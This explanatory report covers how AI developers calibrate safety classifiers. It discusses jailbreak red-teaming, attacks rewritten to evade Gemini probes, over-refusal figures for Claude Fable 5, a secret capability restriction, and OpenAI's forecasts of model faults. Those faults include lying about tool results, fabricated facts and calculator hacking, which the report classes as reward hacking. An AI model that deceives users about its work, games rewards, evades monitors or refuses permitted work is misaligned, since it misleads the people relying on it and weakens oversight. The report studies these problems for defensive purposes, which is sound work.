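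Anthropic hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, because paid testers can't show what real attackers are trying. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic expects to write synthetic ones that resemble it and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic therefore has to keep updating the classifier after release, but it can learn of new attacks from paid testers as well as from criminals.

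### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the first design. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, so they could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the request. The new classifier was more robust but needed 50% more computation than the old pair.

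To save computation, Anthropic then had a small classifier screen everything and pass whatever looked suspicious to a larger one, much as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm.

In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

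The probe has to score an answer while it is still incomplete, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Training the probe to label every token of such an answer harmful would teach it to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

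When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

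| Design | Computing relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and Anthropic puts the figure for the final system at about 1%.

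The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt 2025 design, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, over about 1,700 hours. If the final system were as weak as the rebuilt design, they would have found about four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rebuilt design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. These numbers give little reason to think the final system is more robust than the two before it. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards during the testing.

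### The threshold

Anthropic's prototype withstood the paid attackers, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The researchers had put robustness first and knew this refusal rate was impractical. For the next version, they expanded the constitution's rules on harmless content, trained on more data and set new thresholds.

To set the classifiers' thresholds, Anthropic needed to know what ordinary requests look like. It learned this mainly from WildChat, which holds about a million conversations with ChatGPT, a competitor's product. Anthropic looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in WildChat's longer conversations, and could refuse at most 5% of its single questions. A similar limit applied to OR-Bench,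 a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Anthropic then tested the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

The 2026 experiments are a better test of how well WildChat predicts refusals on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic, respectively. WildChat therefore overstated refusals by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6, so users got fewer refusals than planned. These estimates are close enough for a first setting, and a developer with no users of its own could have made them.

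The final system also ran in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of this traffic to the second stage, and this share largely determines the system's running cost. Anthropic could have estimated the share and the refusal rate from stored conversations, but a live trial also tests the surrounding software under real load, and software errors had already let harmful text through once.

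Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. This overstates the new design's improvement, since a rebuilt version of the first system refused only 0.073%, and the drop from there is about a third. The first system's much looser limits on WildChat probably explain a good part of its higher rate. Two of the newer designs also refused less than the final one, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals of harmless requests in exchange for using much less computation.

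A shadow trial can't settle everything about a threshold. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so someone would have to read the flagged conversations to learn how many were mistakes. The count also leaves out attacks that the system missed. Because the safeguard blocks nobody during the trial, the results can't show whether blocked users would rephrase their question, complain or leave.

The average also hides large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 classifiers on harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude itself would have answered. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. Larger classifiers did better on these questions. Anthropic could measure all of this before release and needed usage data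 only to learn how many users ask such questions. Such filters can also block a whole science by mistake, as users found in 2026 when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 at first blocked almost all biology questions.

### The response

Anthropic didn't need records of use to decide what should happen after a flag. It makes sense to stop an answer partway when the rest might be dangerous, and to add a second check when the first uses little compute but is unreliable. With the second check, the probe can flag about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

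Anthropic also exempts some users from the blocking, after checking that their organisation is legitimate and protects its information properly. The need for this was foreseeable too, because some scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous substances. Usage data could help Anthropic estimate how many people need the exemption and how much staff time vetting them will take.

### Google's probes for Gemini

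Anthropic could use WildChat because people's chats with ChatGPT and Claude are fairly similar, though they may differ more in length. When Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai to estimate computing costs, the average input was about 19,000 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words. A detector trained on short questions may work badly on inputs that long.

Google ran into an extreme form of this problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. The table shows how four kinds of probe performed when the inputs became longer.

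| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over the whole input | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Uses the highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over a million tokens. The second detects the request easily, but a long harmless input has so many tokens that a few are likely to score highly by chance. The third largely avoids both problems by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average. Kramár and colleagues chose this one for their further experiments.

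Google didn't need users to discover this. It knew how long an input Gemini would accept, and the researchers made the long test inputs themselves by combining short requests with public code. They could also have trained every probe on long inputs, but this cost 22 times as much, and a better design made it largely unnecessary.

The same is true of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. The training set had only 41 of them, and the chosen probe missed 26% of those in the test. Google had produced these conversations synthetically and could have made more.

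The harmless examples included real user traffic. The training data had traffic from one Google product and the test data had traffic from another, so the researchers could see how well the probes generalized. The chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of the ordinary coding prompts in the test, which would be a lot on live traffic. When the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, the combination made fewer errors than either one alone.

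Kramár and colleagues also had to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks when they set the threshold. Because attacks are rare, they first counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as a missed attack. The probes then missed too many attacks, so the researchers reduced the weight to ten times. They could have learned from more traffic how rare attacks are, but not how bad it is to miss one.

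Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini, but the probes remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite known attacks to make them harder to recognise, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the filter, missed 21%. So Google knew about the weakness without waiting for real attackers to exploit it, but it can't collect in advance the attacks that people will invent in response to the filter.

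## Claude Fable 5, 2026: blocking almost all biology questions, then fewer

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that it knew were too strict, and it loosened them over the following three months. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5. At first, only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use Mythos 5. Because the two products differ in how readily they refuse requests, Fable 5 is an unusually clear case of refusal calibration.

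### A deliberately broad block

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, its classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user received a notice.

On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said in its launch announcement that it was now diverting most biology and chemistry questions because it worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at practical science. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Without special training for the task, the models beat systems built for work on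 proteins. Anthropic feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, though it added that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict.

Anthropic said the block was too broad. It wanted to release the model quickly and planned to narrow the safeguards afterwards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune at launch that Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first.

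### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this margin for cybersecurity, where the company sorts requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful. Asking a model to find weaknesses in a program is ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it, while asking it to build a chain of attacks on those weaknesses is harmful. Anthropic wanted to block both ambiguous and harmful requests, and it also blocked requests that were probably harmless but somewhat resembled the ambiguous ones.

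The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier usually gives harmful requests a score of 0.8, but an attacker can bring the score down to 0.6 with careful wording. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

Three invented biology requests illustrate what was blocked before and after the update. A patient's question about what a high white blood cell count means is clearly harmless. A student's question about how vaccine makers grow flu virus in eggs is also harmless, but it is close enough to virology that a cautious classifier might block it, so it belongs in the margin. A request for help changing a virus's shell is dual-use, meaning it could help a gene therapist or someone building a weapon. In June, Fable 5 would probably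 have sent all three to Opus 4.8. After the August update, Fable 5 itself should answer the patient, while the request about the shell should still go to a weaker model.

A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves. Many jailbreaks get only one kind of request past the classifiers, and if that kind is in the margin, the attacker gains nothing harmful. Anthropic therefore distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

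How wide the margin should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Anthropic thought that a missed biology request could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a false positive usually meant an answer from Opus 4.8, a good model. This is a strong argument for a wide margin at launch, but a weaker one for keeping it wide once a better classifier is possible. However, developers who used Fable 5 through the API got only a refusal unless they had set up the fallback to Opus 4.8 themselves.

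### How many requests the safeguards stopped

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compiles much higher rates found by outside testers. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are companies that evaluate models, and Agents' Last Exam is a test of long tasks.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share diverted or refused |
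|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in its early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures don't contradict each other. If 3% of sessions concern biology or security and the classifiers block all of them, the average is 3%, but a biologist can't use the model for biology. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. That is a drop of about 38 points, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the questions.

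Anthropic published its figure on the day of release and attributed it to "early data", so it presumably came from staff or from customers with early access. Artificial Analysis also ran its tests before the launch. So both the low average and the high rate on science questions were available before the public used the model.

Users complained immediately. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a story from The Register, lists similar bug reports and puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million, so even a small percentage of them could produce many complaints. Silicon Canals complained that Anthropic was marketing the model for scientific research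 when the model could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker one. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The computational biologist Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from sequencing data, and he wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) recounts that he spent some time writing detailed instructions, only for the classifier to reject them immediately. He had already rewritten several of his laboratory's other programs with the help of Opus models. His request was a programming task that happened to involve biology, and a developer could have foreseen such requests by thinking about what computational biologists do.

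Famulare's problem would have been harder to foresee. A tester who typed "hello!" into a new account would probably have noticed nothing, so something about his account or its settings, rather than the message, may have set off the classifier. Bugs like this are a good reason to collect reports from users, though a few dozen biologists with early access might have found this one too.

### A restriction that users could not see

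Anthropic had also restricted requests for help with developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them. It deliberately made Fable 5's answers to these requests worse, without switching models or notifying the user. The company disclosed this in the 319-page system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

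Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical researchers also build AI models and would get worse help with them.

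By the next day Anthropic had promised to make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggested that the real worry was that rivals, especially in China, might use Claude to build competing models. Hiding the restriction from people like that makes some sense, because if they see a notice, they know to reword the request.

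Anthropic could have discovered its mistake before the launch, without usage data. It had already estimated that the restriction would very rarely apply. The critics objected to a tool that secretly gave worse answers, and Anthropic could have learned this by asking a few outside researchers.

The secrecy would also have made the restriction difficult to calibrate. Without a notice, users who got a slightly bad answer would probably have blamed the model instead of reporting a false positive, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of learning about mistakes.

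### A reported jailbreak and its repair

Fable 5 stayed online for only three days. Researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

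According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government feared that hostile groups would use such jailbreaks. Anthropic thought the report showed only that the Amazon researchers had reached the safety margin and got help with routine defensive work. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request but without pay, told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

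This disagreement is partly about what a safeguard is for. If Anthropic promises that Fable 5 will not look for vulnerabilities, then a prompt that makes it do so is a successful bypass, even if other models can do the same. If the safeguard is meant to keep attackers from gaining abilities they can't get elsewhere, the bypass hardly mattered. Anthropic's comparison supports the second view well, but Anthropic ran it itself and had a great deal to gain from the result.

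It fixed the weakness anyway by working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

That figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and someone who triggers a classifier dozens of times can attract attention in other ways. Anthropic also says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

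After the repair, the new classifier flagged programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive. Anthropic had thus widened the safety margin in response to a report that the company itself said revealed nothing dangerous. That makes sense as a way to get the model back online, but it is poor evidence about where the threshold should have been.

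The repair may not have depended on release. Anthropic needed an example of the technique, and it came from professional researchers, not from logs of criminals using Fable 5. Similar researchers could have found it in earlier testing. Outside testers had already spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but testers rewarded for universal jailbreaks have little reason to report minor ones. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks.

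Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Developers can judge most of this by testing, but they have to watch what people share to learn whether a technique is already circulating.

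### What the August update used

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier, which cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now expect Fable 5 to answer everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and to give more help to doctors and nurses. Anthropic still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

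Anthropic says that over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, used the rules to make new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. This is essentially the method it had used for its first Constitutional Classifiers, and none of the steps requires a record of what people asked Fable 5.

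An investigator with full access to the company on 8 June could have found the harmless uses as well. People had been asking earlier Claude models about their blood tests for years. The investigator could have taken educational questions from biology exams and asked clinicians to list the clinical ones. Anthropic had knowingly chosen to block these requests.

The company lacked time. It says that a classifier needs repeated rounds of training and testing to learn fine distinctions and resist jailbreaks, and that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 "by weeks or months". The update came 59 days after the release, which fits that estimate. For about 19 of those days, only the company's approved partners could use the model, so any help from other users was limited to about 40 days.

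This is a fair argument for releasing early, since programmers and analysts got a better model two months sooner and biologists kept a model roughly as good as the one they already had. But it doesn't show that the developers had to observe real use before they could design the safeguards.

The schedule also depended on staffing. Anthropic had released a first model of this class to selected partners in April and hoped to offer one to everybody, so it had some warning that it would need better classifiers. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. It reported no similar increase for biology. A larger biology team might have finished sooner, but more people can't speed up some rounds of testing. Anthropic may also have had good reasons to put cybersecurity first.

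There is some evidence on the other side, because Anthropic expected usage data to help reduce false positives. At launch, it announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised not to train new Claude models on this data, but gave reducing false positives as one reason for keeping it. In its August account, Anthropic doesn't say that the data helped or mention any particular complaint that led to a new rule. It only invites users to keep sending feedback.

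The complaints may have affected the order in which Anthropic did the work. In September, it presented its newer safeguards as a response to customer feedback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one founder's account, but no test on old conversations could have measured whether people leave when a safeguard keeps stopping them. A developer can learn from it how urgent the repair is, but little about how to make it.

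Usage data probably did help Anthropic measure the result. The company describes the 85% reduction as "across our product surfaces", which suggests that it ran the old and new classifiers on requests from its various products. A set of exam questions couldn't have produced this figure, because the overall reduction depends on how many people ask each kind of question. Traffic from earlier Claude models might have worked nearly as well.

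Traffic from Fable 5 itself was an imperfect measure of demand for help with biology, because people who find that a model won't discuss a subject soon stop asking. The logs of an overly strict product therefore understate how many people want to discuss biology. They also contain few of the long research projects that scientists might have tried if the model had let them. Records from a product with a milder filter may reflect demand better.

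The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. By September, Anthropic was letting eligible business customers use its newest model without this data retention while it prepared a system that would leave the records with those customers.

### What the reductions measure

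A developer can cut false positives by training a classifier that makes better distinctions, by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by allowing things it used to forbid.

Anthropic credits the improvement to a classifier that is better at fine distinctions, and its diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests, with a smaller safety margin. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. A smaller margin makes it easier for attackers to get harmful requests past the classifier, unless the classifier improved enough to compensate. To tell whether Fable 5 became easier to misuse, one would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

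Anthropic published no such figure with the update. It says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. For the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 and 2026, it had published both the refusals of ordinary traffic and the results of attacks, so readers could compare what each design gained and lost. It may have kept the biology figure private to avoid encouraging attackers. Without that figure, outsiders can tell that the update made the model more convenient, but they have to take the company's word that it remained as safe.

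Usage data would do little to fill this gap, because logs contain few real attempts to build such weapons, and the ones a classifier misses are the hardest to find. Experts would have to write harmful requests, disguise them, and test both classifiers on the same requests. Anthropic could have done that before the release and again in August, and may have done so without reporting the numbers.

Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, Anthropic said it was the reduction in all biology fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said it was the reduction in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, Anthropic was willing by then to let Fable 5 answer at least 85% of the biology requests it had diverted in June. The September description would allow for a smaller overall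 reduction, because it excludes requests from professional researchers, which Anthropic still diverts.

The September announcement introduced Fable 5.1 and new cybersecurity safeguards. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now let everyone ask Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write the code to exploit them. Less than three months earlier, in June, the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, which was part of the reason the model was taken offline.

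The comparison is also with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by then presumably included the July classifier that had flagged more routine coding. Some of the 60% may therefore only reverse that increase. But Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the new safeguards also cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at release. They still act more often than those on Opus 5. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic kept a wider margin for it while continuing to work on the classifiers.

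Developers therefore have to partly recalibrate refusals for each stronger model. A threshold that suited a weak model may be too lax for one that can give an attacker real help, even if users ask both the same questions. Developers can find this out by testing the new model's abilities, but not from records of how people used the old one.

### Verified access for professionals

Some false positives will remain however good the classifier becomes, because a scientist and a person with bad intentions could ask the same questions in the same words, and no system that reads only the words can tell them apart. Anthropic gives two examples of beneficial research that could raise such questions. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood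 pressure crash.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the choice as one between access and catastrophe. Verified access eases that tradeoff by using information about the person asking. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question about viruses means harm. A classifier that sees only the question has to allow or block all of them. If a vetting process admits 90% of the honest people and 1% of the dangerous ones, only about one in 900,000 of those it admits means harm. The other 10% of honest people still get the weaker model.

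Anthropic let selected cybersecurity defenders use Mythos 5 under such an arrangement from the first day, but biologists had to wait for one. In June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a trusted access programme within weeks. By the launch of Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which gives professionals a version of Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards suited to research. A similar Cyber Verification Program covered weaker Claude models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos to it.

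The need for these programmes was obvious beforehand, and Anthropic had already exempted some vetted organisations from its earlier classifiers. Setting one up means deciding whom to trust and what proof to ask for, which depends more on knowledge of laboratories and institutions than on chat logs. The logs become valuable once the programme is running, because they can show whether a vetted user's requests fit the work they described or whether somebody else has taken over the account.

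The main weakness of vetting is that it favours people at established institutions. In September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may have an equally good reason to ask but much more trouble proving it. A vetted scientist may also turn out to be dangerous, so Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place for the people it admits.

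## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting a new model's failures from old conversations

Anthropic might have been able to measure its new biology filter nearly as well with traffic from earlier Claude models as with traffic from Fable 5. OpenAI has tested this kind of substitution by having new ChatGPT models answer messages that people wrote to older ones. It then compared their failures with those in real traffic after release.

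OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a new model will misbehave, which can help a developer decide what to fix first, what to monitor, and whether to release the model. The simulation doesn't block anything itself. Williams and colleagues describe the research in full, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a shorter account.

### One fault from start to finish

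One of the faults OpenAI tracks is lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this, the researchers started with people's conversations with GPT-5.2.

The researchers drew user messages at random. For each one, they kept the conversation up to and including that message and discarded the rest. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to look up a train time and then wrote "and on Sundays?" If the researchers drew the second message, they would keep both messages and GPT-5.2's first answer, and discard its second answer.

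GPT-5.4 then wrote a new second answer, under conditions as close as possible to the real product's. If its search failed but it gave a Sunday train time and claimed to have found it, it was lying about tools. The researchers simulated only one answer per conversation, because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

An automated audit next searched the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers added any that mattered, then finalised the instructions that another model, GPT-5 Thinking, would use to recognise each kind. They had to use the same instructions before and after release, or a change in the grading could look like a change in the model.

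The grader found lying about tools in 198.2 of every 100,000 simulated GPT-5.4 answers. The rate for GPT-5.2 in real use had been 65.0, so the forecast was a roughly threefold increase. In real conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026, the same grader found a rate of 206.8, which made the forecast 4% too low. An investigator with GPT-5.2's logs could have made this forecast the day before release, but nobody could have made it just by reasoning about the model.

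### How accurate the forecasts were

Some forecasts were less accurate. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of answer OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were ways of misleading the user.

OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these prompts when deciding whether to launch a model. The second method was to assume that each fault would be as common as in the previous model.

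When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. The difficult prompts covered only some kinds of forbidden answer. Where both methods could make a prediction, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%.

Those percentages are based on 13 predictions, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the test couldn't show any change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7. The simulation still looks better, but the difference could easily be luck.

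The researchers also checked the forecast rates for 20 faults in each of three releases. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation is high partly because some faults are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 stated things it had reason to think false about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and a forecast that got little more than this ordering right would already correlate well. The median error, which is easier to interpret, was a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7.

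The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
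| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each fault's rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but some of its errors were large. Many faults were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, and the old rate is hard to improve on as a forecast for these. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

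A developer doesn't know before release which faults will change that much. In the forecasts, the rates of eight of GPT-5.4's faults differed from GPT-5.2's measured rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of the eight moved in the predicted direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were forecast to become rarer but became more common.

It is safer to compare a new model's simulated rate with the previous model's simulated rate than with the rate measured in real use. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the rate that the researchers measured in real use of GPT-5.2 was 56.0. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with that measured rate suggests a sharp fall, but comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is closer to what happened. OpenAI now reports its forecasts by comparing simulations.

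The results for the earlier releases are retrospective, and only one of the two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts was registered before that model's release. The researchers registered this first set on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

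After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. The simulation still forecast rates better than difficult prompts did, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers say it should not count as confirmation. The evidence that simulation beats OpenAI's older tests is still weak.

### Calculator hacking and the largest errors

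If a method only measured known faults, users would be left to discover the unknown ones. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the best evidence that simulation can reveal a new fault. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI regards this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

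The researchers' audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations identified calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. GPT-5's users had never encountered this fault, but their conversations were enough to elicit it from GPT-5.1. People's requests had stayed much the same, but the new model responded to them differently.

This is only one success, though, and the researchers already knew what there was to find. Calculator hacking was also fairly common. The researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for other new faults and found none, but a search that size can rule out only faults that occur more than about once in 35,000 answers, and only if the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

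Calculator hacking was also the simulation's worst failure. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The problem had become three times as common, but a developer relying on the forecast would have concluded that it was nearly solved.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users. In a perfect simulation, it would misbehave as often in these answers as in its real ones, so any difference must come from the simulated conditions. The researchers then compared these answers with its answers to messages from GPT-5.2's users to isolate the effect of using old conversations.

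The largest errors came mainly from flaws in the simulated conditions. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and say they have since fixed this.

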